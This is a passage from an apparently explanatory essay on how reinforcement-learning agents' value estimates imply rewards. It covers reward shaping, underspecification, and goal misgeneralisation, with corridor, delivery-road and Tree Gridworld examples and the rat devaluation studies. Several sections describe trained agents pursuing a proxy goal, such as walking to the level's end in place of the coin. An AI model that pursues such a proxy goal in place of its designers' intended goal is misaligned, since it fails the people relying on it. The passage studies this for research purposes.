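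$$V(x,t) = \max_a \big[\, u_S(t,x) + V(x'_a, t+1) \,\big],$$

where $x'_a$ is the state that follows action $a$. The short-term utility doesn't depend on the action, so it comes out of the maximum:

$$u_S(t,x) = V(x,t) - \max_a V(x'_a, t+1).$$

The comment reverses these two terms. Suppose the score is the final number, and the table stores a value of 60 for the number 23 with one turn left. The best available result is 70, so $u_S$ must be 60 − 70 = −10, which gives the stored value when added to 70. The reversed formula makes $u_S$ +10, which gives a value of 80 instead of 60.

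It also matters that the payment is the same for every action. If each action earned $V(x,t) - V(x'_a, t+1)$ instead, the table would still be correct, but all actions would be equally good, and the utility wouldn't explain why the system chose one over another. The corrected formula is the earlier result for $\hat V$ with no discounting and no true reward at intermediate steps.

With discounting added, Wentworth's test distinguishes the two corridor agents. The table of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 passes because each entry is 0.9 times the next and the only reward comes on entering cell 4. After the coin moves, these estimates are coherent, but for an outcome the designers didn't intend. The shuttling agent's table fails. A reward of 13 for entering cell 4 would justify the 13 in cell 3, but cell 2 should then hold 11.7, not 12, so the whole table can be correct only if there are rewards along the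 way.

### An implied reward for any estimate

If every value estimate has an implied reward, we may learn nothing from finding one. Wentworth makes a similar point about utility over whole histories. We can describe any system, even a rock, as a maximiser by giving a high score to whatever it does and a low score to everything else.

The mathematics supports the objection. For fixed transitions and a fixed discount, each $\hat Q$ implies one reward, and each reward has one optimal $Q^*$. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the matching result for the action values of any fixed policy, and *SequenceMatch* (2023) proves it for a version that adds a bonus for randomness in the policy. The implied reward therefore contains exactly the same information as the estimate.

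For example, suppose an arbitrary table for the original corridor gives right and left the values 3 and 5 in cell 0, 6 and 2 in cell 1, 1 and 4 in cell 2, and 7 and 8 in cell 3. A greedy agent that starts in cell 3 walks left to cell 1 and then goes back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever. It is optimal for a reward function that gives right and left −2.4 and 0.5 in cell 0, 2.4 and −2.5 in cell 1, −6.2 and −1.4 in cell 2, and 7 and 4.4 in cell 3. Calling this list of eight rewards the agent's goal would teach us nothing about the agent, because the list has as many numbers as the value table it was calculated from.

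The trained estimate also has eight values, but the reward they imply is just 10 for entering cell 4 and nothing for anything else. That reward and the rules of the corridor are enough to work out all eight values and predict the agent's choice in every cell. A random table would almost never imply a reward with such a short description. The reward's simplicity is therefore informative, whereas some implied reward was bound to exist.

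A reward can fail the final-outcome test and still be a useful description of an agent. A comment under Wentworth's essay gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour at all times. The second wish is about his conduct along the way, so no utility over final outcomes captures it, but it is still a real preference and helps predict what Bob will do. Similarly, a reward for each step in cell 3 might describe an agent well if the agent kept returning to similar places elsewhere.

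A more serious problem is that the formula can represent an agent's ignorance as a preference. If the coin is back in cell 4 and a new door makes a step left from cell 0 lead straight to cell 3, the best route from cell 0 is through the door, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that learned its estimates before the change still has 6.56 for left and 7.29 for right, so it goes right and takes the longer route. The implied reward for using the door is 6.56 − 0.9 × 10 = −2.44, as if the agent disliked the door. It is much more plausible that the agent had no chance to learn where the door leads during training.

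The formula can't distinguish these explanations, because it combines the new transitions with an estimate that the agent learned under the old ones. Using it means assuming that the agent's choices already take the door into account, so any remaining difference is counted as reward. Likewise, with the moved coin, an agent that wants to reach cell 4 and one that wrongly expects a coin there would have the same table and walk right in the same way. Telling them apart takes further evidence, such as how the agent behaves in other environments and how quickly experience corrects its behavior.

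### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Another possible objection is that too many rewards fit the same pattern of behaviour equally well. This differs from the objection that it is too easy to find a reward that fits a single value estimate.

In the original corridor, raising the two action values in cell 2 to 109 and 107.29 did not change the greedy agent's behaviour. It does change the implied reward, which now adds 100 for every step out of cell 2 and subtracts 90 for every step into it, on top of 10 for the coin. Read literally, this reward would suggest that the agent has strong preferences about cell 2, although nothing in its behaviour suggests any.

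The payments of 100 and −90 are an example of potential-based shaping. Choose any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, set it to 0 where the episode ends, and add a term to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the example, $\Phi$ is −100 in cell 2 and 0 elsewhere. Over a run through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, the added terms are

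$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) + \dots$$

Each potential except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent can't influence because it depends only on where the run starts. Every policy's total from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from every action value in state $s$, which is the same as adding a constant to all the action values in a cell.

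Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this form of shaping as a safe way to add training rewards that guide an agent towards its task. Multiplying the reward by a positive number is also always safe, but they proved that any other addition can make an agent's policy suboptimal in some environment, unless the designers know more about how the environment works.

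A mistaken starting estimate can have exactly the same effect as the extra reward used in shaping. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its action values. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

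Shaping with the optimal value $V^*$ as the potential can even remove the coin from the description. Taking the coin from cell 3 then gives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and every other step to the right also gives 0. Steps to the left give −0.73, −1.54, −1.71 and −1.9 in cells 0 to 3, and the sizes of these penalties are the action gaps. An agent optimal for "10 for the coin" is therefore also optimal for a reward that gives nothing for the coin and penalizes going left. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) uses the undiscounted version of this result to score each step of a language model's reasoning. The amount by which a step falls short of the best available one can replace the original reward.

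An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour can't resolve this ambiguity. In *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020) infer a reward from behaviour, assuming that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$. If it goes right nine times as often as left, the two values differ by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Working back from the states where the episode ends, they turn these differences into rewards by solving a set of linear equations in each state. They describe the result as recovering the true reward, but the equations fix only the differences between actions. Adding the same number to every action's reward in a state gives another solution, so one number per state remains free, which is the same freedom that a potential provides.

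Access to $\hat Q$ removes the freedom, because $\hat Q$ implies only one reward. But the extra precision barely helps identify a goal, since the agent with 109 in cell 2 acts just like the agent with 9. It makes more sense to treat all rewards that differ by shaping or positive scaling as the same goal. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a rule for picking one standard reward from each set that differs by shaping, so that researchers can compare goals without shaping affecting the result.

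Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that ambiguity about the reward matters only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use. If the coin always stays where it was in training, it doesn't matter whether the reward is for reaching the coin or for reaching cell 4. If the coin might move, the two rewards favour opposite actions, and a single run in the new corridor is enough to tell them apart. Skalse and colleagues note that earlier studies similarly reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks.

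Two rewards can also look interchangeable when one is attached to actions and the other to moves between cells. The penalties for going left were identical in both forms until the door from cell 0 to cell 3 was added. If the penalty is attached to the action "left", using the door incurs a penalty of 0.73, so the best policy avoids it. If the reward is attached to the move between cells, as the shaping formula requires, going from cell 0 to cell 3 gives 0.9 × 10 − 7.29 = 1.71, so the best policy uses the door, as it would for the coin. Only this shaped version is equivalent to the original goal.

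Jenner and colleagues give a test for the difference. If an added reward is pure shaping, all endless runs from the same starting state collect the same discounted total of it, and they prove the converse. (An episode that ends counts as an endless run with no reward after that point.) They also show that any addition that fails the test changes the optimal policy in some environment, even among environments that respect known limits on movement, such as the agent being unable to jump from cell 0 to cell 4. The proof requires that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, separate actions could lead to them. Left and right satisfy this in the corridor.

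For the moved coin, the addition to test is the column of residuals, +10 for entering cell 4 and −10 for taking the coin. Starting from cell 2, going right gives a total of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while going left for the coin and then staying in cell 0 gives −9. These totals differ by 18, so no potential can account for the error. Rescaling can't either, because the two rewards make opposite directions optimal.

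## Why does training leave errors that favour a proxy goal?

When the coin moved to cell 0, the corridor agent's value estimate was wrong in two places. One error added a reward of 10 at the far end, and the other cancelled the reward of 10 for the coin. Random errors would rarely combine to look like a goal, and would more likely leave an agent wandering or stuck. Training leaves patterned errors because it corrects the estimate only in the situations it covers. In those situations, a sign that reward is coming can be as useful for estimating value as whatever produces the reward.

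### Different estimates that fit the same data

The agent in that example couldn't see the coin, so it had no way to follow it. Suppose instead that it receives two signals for each action. The end signal $E(s,a)$ is 0.9 raised to the number of further steps the agent would need, after taking the action, to enter cell 4. The coin signal $C(s,a)$ is the same quantity for reaching the coin. The value estimate is a weighted sum of the two:

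$$\hat Q(s,a) = w_E\,E(s,a) + w_C\,C(s,a).$$

While the coin is in cell 4, the two signals are equal. In cell 2, both are 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left, so any two weights that add up to 10, such as 10 and 0 or 0 and 10, give the correct values of 9 and 7.29. The same is true in every other cell, so all these weights fit the training data equally well. When the coin is moved to cell 0, the coin signal in cell 2 becomes 0.729 for right and 0.9 for left. The agent then heads for the end if $w_E$ is larger and for the coin if $w_C$ is larger.

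D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on new data of the kind it trained on. They retrained the same systems with small arbitrary changes, such as a different random seed, which can set the network's starting weights. Copies that scored about the same on ordinary tests behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs specially designed to probe a system's behaviour. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

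Those systems only made predictions, but the corridor example shows how a seed could determine where an agent goes. Each update changes a weight in proportion to the estimate's error multiplied by that weight's signal. The signals are equal in training, so both weights change by the same amount and their difference stays fixed. If $w_C$ starts at 0.2 and $w_E$ at −0.1, they finish at 5.15 and 4.85, and the agent turns towards the coin when the coin is moved. If the starting weights are swapped, the agent walks to the end. Given the same experience, the two agents have identical value estimates throughout training.

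D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where a misleading feature does improve performance in training. Their example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image didn't show, so the best predictor for the training data would use the ink. Retraining with another random seed wouldn't help, because every well-trained copy would share the fault.

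### What decides between them

Langosco and colleagues found that their agents misgeneralised consistently across several random seeds, which suggests a systematic bias. If the random starting weights determined which goal an agent learned, some seeds would produce agents that pursued the coin and others would produce agents that pursued the end of the level.

Differences in signal strength are one possible source of these errors. Suppose the end signal reaches the network at three times its usual strength, as might happen if the coin is a small detail on a screen full of walls and floor. If both weights start at zero, each update changes the end's weight three times as much as the coin's. Training finishes with weights of 3 on the tripled end signal and 1 on the coin signal, so the end accounts for nine tenths of the estimate. Small differences in the starting weights can't reverse this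 imbalance. With the coin in cell 0, going right from cell 2 scores 9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.729 = 8.83 and going left scores 7.46, so the agent walks to the end.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a decision rule a "shortcut" if it performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. A proxy goal is a similar idea applied to rewards. Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralisation requires both a proxy and training varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work after the environment changes. Without that variety, the agent may just memorise sequences of actions. Both conditions are common, so they expect the outcome to depend mostly on whether the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal. It might be easier because it uses simpler features or gives feedback more often.

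The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests a geometrical reason why training might favour simpler goals. In a network with three adjustable weights, a goal that fixes one weight leaves a surface of settings that work, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line. Training should be more likely to land on the surface. "Go to the end of the level" probably takes fewer weights to encode than "pick up the coin and go to the end", so by this argument training should favour the first. The post presents this as a guess and reports no experiments to test it.

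A comment below the post suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how many settings would work. One of the post's examples fits this. An agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. It first learned to chop every tree it found, and only later to leave enough for regrowth. Indiscriminate chopping earned less in the long run, so training favoured replacing it. In the corridor, "go to the end" earns as much as "go to the coin", so if the agent learns "go to the end" first, training does not push it to learn "go to the coin".

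### How value spreads back from the reward

Another reason value estimates depend on proxies is that they must predict reward well before it arrives, so they have to rely on signs that appear early.

Temporal-difference learning learns these signs by passing value backwards. Suppose all estimates in the corridor start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent walks from cell 0 to the coin on each run. On the first run, every step before the last is between cells with estimates of 0, so no estimate changes until the agent takes the coin. The estimate for cell 3 then rises to 5, halfway to its target of 10. On the second run, the step from cell 2 leads to a cell with an estimate of 5, so the target for cell 2 is 4.5 and its estimate rises to 2.25. Each later run passes some value one cell further back.

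| After run | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

With enough runs, the estimates approach 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. Cell 2 gains value only because cell 3 reliably follows it. The update is the same whether or not the earlier situation helps cause the reward.

When a network describes situations by shared features, this process can move value away from the coin altogether. For example, the agent with two signals might see the coin only from the cell next to it. The coin signal would then be 1 for a step onto the coin and 0 for every other action, while the end signal would work as before. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is still 0.5.

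On the first run, only the step onto the coin produces an error. Both signals are 1 at that step, so each weight rises to 5. On the second run, the step from cell 2 to cell 3 has an estimate of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 and a target of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The coin signal is 0 there, so only the end's weight rises, to 7.03. On the next and last step, the estimate for taking the coin is 7.03 + 5 = 12.03. That is too high, so the correction lowers the end's weight to 6.01 and the coin's to 3.99.

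Further runs bring the weight on the end signal towards 10 and the weight on the sight of the coin towards 0. No other pair gives the right value in every cell, because the coin is seen only at the last step and so can't contribute to cell 0's value of 7.29. The sight of the coin therefore ends up with no value of its own, although the coin was the only source of reward. If someone then moves the coin to cell 0, an agent in cell 1 will walk away from it, because stepping onto the coin scores 6.56 and walking away scores 8.1. Unlike the agents whose direction depended on the seed, this agent would make the same mistake after any successful training run.

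Psychologists call a similar process secondary reinforcement, in which something that regularly precedes food or relief becomes rewarding itself. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes learned value functions in these terms, as turning predictors of reward into rewards. The effect is easy to see when a critic trains an actor, because the environment gives reward only once per run but the critic gives feedback at every step. A key can gain value in this way because it opens a rewarding chest, and an agent may then collect more keys than it can use.

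### Rare exceptions in training

In these examples, the coin never moved during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a proxy goal can persist even when training includes some situations that distinguish it from the intended goal. They call each version of an environment a level, such as a corridor with the coin in a particular cell. They scale rewards so that the total always lies between 0 and 1.

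A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than $C$. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of $C$-distinguishing levels rises from $\alpha$ in training to $\beta$ afterwards, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

Training rarely finds the exact best policy, so the theorem is about the set of policies whose average training return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy after the shift and loses more than $\beta C$ of the true return.

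The proof constructs such a policy. The policy pursues the proxy in every level and, where several policies are optimal for the proxy, uses one that performs badly on the true goal in the distinguishing levels. Because all returns lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most 1 in the distinguishing levels, and it loses nothing in the others. Its average training loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. After the shift, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels.

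With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 afterwards. The corridor fits these numbers if we divide its rewards by 10 and start the agent in cell 1. Suppose the coin is in cell 4 in 99% of training runs and in cell 0 in the rest. An agent that always walks to the end collects the best possible return of 0.81 when the coin is in cell 4. When the coin is in cell 0, it collects 0, though stepping left would earn 1. Its average training loss is therefore 0.01. If the coin is always in cell 0 after training, the agent loses 1 every time. The agent can be allowed to see the coin throughout, since the theorem assumes that a policy can take the level into account.

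The theorem establishes that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not how likely it is. An agent that always fetches the coin is also within the tolerance, because its loss is zero. Which of the two agents emerges depends on the network's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to learn some solutions before others that fit equally well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they don't model this bias. If the agent can see the coin from anywhere, only signal weights of 0 for the end and 10 for the coin give exact values for both positions of the coin, so even rare exceptions favour these weights. But rare exceptions produce few updates, and training may stop while the end still has the larger weight.

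In this corridor, any $\alpha$ above 0.01 would rule out the agent that always walks to the end, because its training loss would exceed $\varepsilon$. But with several kinds of distinguishing level, an agent could stay within the tolerance by pursuing the proxy only in the rarest kind, and it would still lose heavily if that kind became common after training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training to minimise the worst-case shortfall instead excludes such policies, and their experiments partly support this.

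### Why a limited agent can gain from a proxy

Proxies can also be useful. An agent with limited time, memory or foresight may earn more of the intended reward if its designers train it on a different one. Singh, Lewis and Barto state the idea as a search problem. A fitness function $F$ scores everything an agent does in its lifetime, and the designer looks for the reward function $r$ that leads to the highest expected fitness:

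$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,F(h_r)\,],$$

where $h_r$ is the history of an agent that learns from $r$ in a randomly drawn environment. A reward that simply pays for fitness is one of the candidates, so the best reward can't do worse, and the interesting cases are those where it does better.

In one of Singh, Lewis and Barto's experiments, an agent on a six-by-six grid gained fitness only by eating. Drinking earned none, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

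*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reports a much larger gain. A simulated bird searched three corridors for worms, which it could see only when it reached them. After it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird planned with a model that wrongly treated its current view as all it needed to know, so it kept expecting food where it had found some before. When rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The planning bird ate 408.7 with the best reward the researchers found, which gave far more weight to actions it hadn't tried recently than to eating.

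Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) measured how the benefit of a proxy reward changes with the agent's limits in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, it moved at random and no reward could help. With eight steps, it could always plan a route to the worm, and the true reward was the best one. The proxy helped at depths between these, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. In another test, an agent with an approximate value estimate had to swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line. Rewarding it for the height of the tip helped it finish sooner at every resolution of the estimate except the coarsest.

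These gains depend on the agent's limits. Singh and colleagues note that a reward for fitness alone would suffice if the agent had enough time in an unchanging environment and a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy. Finding a good proxy can also take a lot of work. In one experiment, they tried 54,000 reward functions. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call such results "weak mitigation" because the results show only that helpful rewards exist.

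### The comparison with evolution

Singh, Lewis and Barto's framework treats evolution as the designer of an animal's rewards. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but an animal can't easily learn from a reward that arrives a generation later. Built-in rewards for eating, exploring and playing let it learn much sooner. Langosco and colleagues use the same comparison with evolution to explain why trained agents might acquire proxy goals. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

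The comparison supports the claim that proxies are common and useful, but it is weaker evidence about what training does to a value estimate. In the experiments, a search program chose the proxy reward and the agent learned from it. Ordinary training keeps the designers' reward fixed and changes only the agent's estimates and policy, so the experiments don't show that an agent trained on the true reward will form a proxy. The search also differed from natural selection because it ranked every candidate by an explicit fitness score. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) is closer to biology because its simulated agents inherit reward functions from their parents, and their births and deaths depend on their own age and energy.

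Learned value also differs from a built-in reward in how long it lasts. Singh and colleagues point out that a learned reinforcer loses its effect unless the original reward keeps following it, whereas an animal's drive to explore persists without such pairing. Similarly, if a corridor agent kept learning after the coin moved, its estimate for the last step would fall. With a learning rate of 0.5, three visits to the empty end would reduce it from 10 to 1.25. But engineers often stop training before deploying an agent, and the estimate then stays at 10 however many times the agent finds nothing there.

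## How does a change of environment make a sound estimate wrong?

A value estimate can be accurate at the end of training and become wrong later, even though the network doesn't change. In the corridor, the 9 for going right from cell 2 depends on the reward (10 for entering cell 4), the dynamics (two steps right lead there) and the policy (the agent keeps going right after its first step). Training combines all of this into one number. If the reward, the dynamics or the policy changes, an agent that stores only the number can't calculate the new value and has to learn it from experience.

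### Four changes and their effects

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) traces distribution shift to five parts of the interaction between agent and environment: where episodes start, what the agent observes, how its policy turns into actions, how states follow one another, and what reward the environment gives. It separately treats mismatches that arise only because learning has changed the policy. For value estimates, it helps to distinguish four cases: unfamiliar states, altered dynamics, relocated reward and a change in the agent's own behaviour.

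Unfamiliar states expose errors that training never corrected, although the correct values stay the same. For example, the corridor table with 12.29 in cell 0 did no harm until an agent started in cell 1.

When the environment's dynamics change, the correct values change too, often far from the alteration. If someone builds a wall between cells 3 and 4, the correct value of every cell in the corridor becomes 0. The value of cell 0 falls from 7.29 to 0, although each step from it works exactly as it did in training.

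Moving a reward can have an equally wide effect, as the coin example showed. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes a test called LoCA (local change adaptation), in which an episode can end in one of two places. The first gives a reward of 4 and the second gives 2, until the experimenters cut the 4 to 1. This single change alters the best destination for almost every starting point. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) explains that the agent gets no signal that anything has changed, and that to pass the test it must also correct its behaviour in places it hasn't visited recently.

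An estimate of a particular policy's value can also become wrong when the agent's own behaviour changes. In the original corridor, an agent that steps left or right at random collects 4.72 on average from cell 2. Once it learns to walk straight to the coin, it collects 9, so the estimate of 4.72 is far too low even though the corridor hasn't changed. Q-learning avoids this problem in principle because it estimates $Q^*$ rather than the value of the agent's current policy. But the agent's behaviour still determines which states it visits, and so which of its estimates get corrected.

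These cases can overlap. If the agent's input includes the coin's position, moving the coin produces unfamiliar states but leaves the rule "10 for reaching the coin" unchanged. If the input is only the agent's own position, moving the coin looks like a change of reward. The distinctions still matter in practice, because an agent's success with one kind of change is poor evidence that it will cope with another. Wibowo and colleagues examined published benchmarks and small grid experiments and found that the ranking of learning methods depended on which part changed, with no method always best.

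### When rare errors become common

For unfamiliar states, a simple bound relates the average error after the change to the average error in training. Let $d(s)$ be the share of time the agent spends in state $s$ during training, $d'(s)$ the share afterwards, and $e(s)$ the error of the estimate there. If no state becomes more than $C$ times as common, so that $d'(s) \le C\,d(s)$ everywhere, then

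$$\sum_s d'(s)\,|e(s)| \;\le\; C \sum_s d(s)\,|e(s)|.$$

This follows from replacing each $d'(s)$ on the left with $C\,d(s)$, which is at least as large because $C$ is the largest value of the importance ratio $d'(s)/d(s)$.

Suppose the agent spends 0.1% of its training time in certain states, and its value estimate is off by 100 in those states and exact everywhere else. The mean error is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, which would look excellent in a training report. If the agent later spends half its time in those states, the mean error is 50. The importance ratio in those states is 0.5/0.001 = 500, and 500 × 0.1 = 50, so the error here reaches the upper bound.

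*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the same inequality for squared error. In the example, the mean squared error rises from 10 to 5,000. Its square root, which is in the same units as the value, rises from about 3.2 to 70.7, a factor of $\sqrt{500}$.

The training error gives no finite bound on the error in states the agent never visited in training. Their $d(s)$ is 0, so no finite $C$ satisfies the condition once the agent starts to visit them. The estimate could have zero error in training and an error of a million in such a state. Assumptions about how the network generalises could narrow the range of possible errors.

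Researchers who study learning from recorded data call the largest ratio a concentrability coefficient. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a coefficient for the optimal policy alone from a much more demanding one for all policies. For example, if an agent always walks right through the corridor, its recordings cover the whole optimal route but contain no step to the left. A learner could copy the route but would have no evidence about what a step left is worth. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a finite coefficient for the optimal policy means that enough data will yield a nearly optimal policy. If that coefficient is infinite, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than the policy that collected the data.

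The bound also assumes that the correct values stay the same. When the coin moves and the agent's input is only its position, the agent may visit every cell as often as before, so that $C = 1$. But the estimate for entering cell 4, which was exact, is now 10 too high. A ratio of visits doesn't reflect this error, because the states are familiar and only their correct values have changed.

### Stale values after a road closes

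If the agent keeps learning, experience will eventually correct an outdated estimate. How long that takes depends on the learning rate and on how far the agent's decision is from the change.

Suppose a delivery agent chooses between a short road, which it values at 9, and a long one, which it values at 7. Both estimates are correct until the short road closes. From then on, a trip by the short road ends in failure with no reward, so the target for its estimate is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each failure removes a tenth of the estimate:

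| Failed trips | Short road | Long road | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | Short |
| 1 | 8.1 | 7 | Short |
| 2 | 7.29 | 7 | Short |
| 3 | 6.56 | 7 | Long |

The agent fails three times before it changes its choice. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would fail 26 times. Until it switches, it drives competently to a closed road, and an observer could think its goal is to reach that road.

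The delay grows if the agent discovers the closure further along. Suppose the short road leads to a bridge, the agent values being at the bridge at 10, and the discount factor is 0.9, which again gives 9 for choosing the short road. Then the bridge collapses. On the first failed trip, the agent updates its estimate for the road before it finds out about the collapse, so the target is still 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the estimate doesn't change. The estimate for the bridge then falls to 9. On the second trip, the target for the road is 8.1, and its estimate falls only to 8.91. The agent needs nine failed trips before its estimate for the road drops below 7, three times as many as when it discovered the closure one step earlier.

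Changes for the better can be harder to discover than changes for the worse, because a greedy agent corrects an overestimate by acting on it but avoids options it underestimates. If the short road reopens after the agent has switched to the long one, the agent still values the short road at 6.56 and the long road at 7. It therefore never tries the short road again or learns that it is open.

### Rats and devalued food

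Psychologists study a similar failure in animals using a procedure called outcome devaluation. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. They then return the rat to the lever but deliver no food. The rat can't learn during this test that pressing now leads to something it doesn't want, so any change in its pressing must come from what it already knows.

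After moderate training, rats press the lever less once the food pellets have lost their appeal, but after extensive training they keep pressing. To explain the difference, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, suggest that the brain has two ways to evaluate an action. A cache stores one number for the action's long-run value, as the corridor table does. A tree search works out the value each time by following the likely consequences step by step. The search reaches the pellet and uses its new value, while the cached number contains no information about pellets.

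In their model, the system with the less uncertain estimate of an action's value controls the choice. Early in training this is the search, because each new experience immediately affects its values for every state, whereas bootstrapping passes information to the cache slowly. With more training, the cache's estimates become less uncertain. The search adds some computational error at every step, so the cache eventually has the less uncertain estimate for the lever press, which is further from the food. Entering the magazine takes one step less to evaluate, so the search stays in control of that action. The search also stays in control when rats learn two actions for two different foods, because they have less experience of each and the cache improves more slowly.

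Simulations of this model reproduced the pattern in the rat experiments, including the continued sensitivity of magazine entries, though the animal evidence for that sensitivity is weaker. The effects of brain lesions also suggest that there are two systems. Damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, leaves rats sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes them insensitive even after moderate training.

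The effect of long training is less certain in people. *The evaluation of devaluation* reports that several attempts to repeat the best-known human result failed, and its own preregistered experiment, which used money instead of food, also found no effect of extra training. It suggests that some apparent habits arose because the procedure hadn't really devalued the reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* instead changed the task so that pressing a key lowered the chance of a reward. In three preregistered experiments, people who had trained for three days reduced their pressing as much as people with less training. Even in rats, the amount of training isn't the only factor. In an experiment from *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, extensively trained rats stayed sensitive to devaluation when rewards came slowly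 but not when they came quickly, although the faster schedule also gave them more food in total.

The animal evidence supports the distinction between cached and computed values better than it supports any rule about when habits form. We don't need an experiment to show that an artificial agent that is greedy in $\hat Q$ uses cached values, because we know that it chooses by a stored number.

An agent can also store value in two parts. The successor representation, which *Reward Bases* describes, keeps a table $M$ of how often the agent expects to visit each state from each other state, with later visits discounted, and a separate list $r$ of the reward in each state. The values are then

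$$V = M r.$$

If the agent learns that a reward has changed, it can correct $r$ and recalculate every value at once, but $M$ still reflects the old dynamics and policy. Suppose a corridor agent computed $M$ while always walking right, and now learns that the coin is in cell 0. It immediately sets the value of entering cell 4 to 0. But in cell 2 it finds no reason to go left, because $M$ is based on the old policy, under which the agent would turn round after one step left, walk right and never reach the coin. It correctly goes left only in cell 1, where one step reaches the coin.

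*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment with people that separates changed rewards from changed dynamics. Participants learn two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. The experimenters then swap either the two rewards or the two final stimuli, without showing the opening stimuli again, and ask which opening stimulus the participants prefer. Both swaps reverse the correct answer. A learner that relied on $M$ and $r$ could adjust at once to swapped rewards, but would need to relearn $M$ if the final stimuli were swapped.

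### When the agent changes its own surroundings

An agent sometimes moves itself into situations its training didn't prepare it for, even though nobody has altered the environment. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this with Tree Gridworld, the task in which an agent first learned to chop down every tree it could reach.

The agent moves on a 10 × 10 grid that starts with ten trees and earns 1 for each tree it chops. Whenever there are $n < 10$ trees, a new one appears at each step with probability

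$$\max\!\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

This is 0.29 with nine trees standing, 0.22 with five, 0.09 with one and one in a million with none. In the long run an agent can't chop trees faster than they grow, so one that keeps nine standing can get about three times as much reward as one that keeps a single tree. The agent learns continuously, without episodes or resets, in 256 copies of the grid at once.

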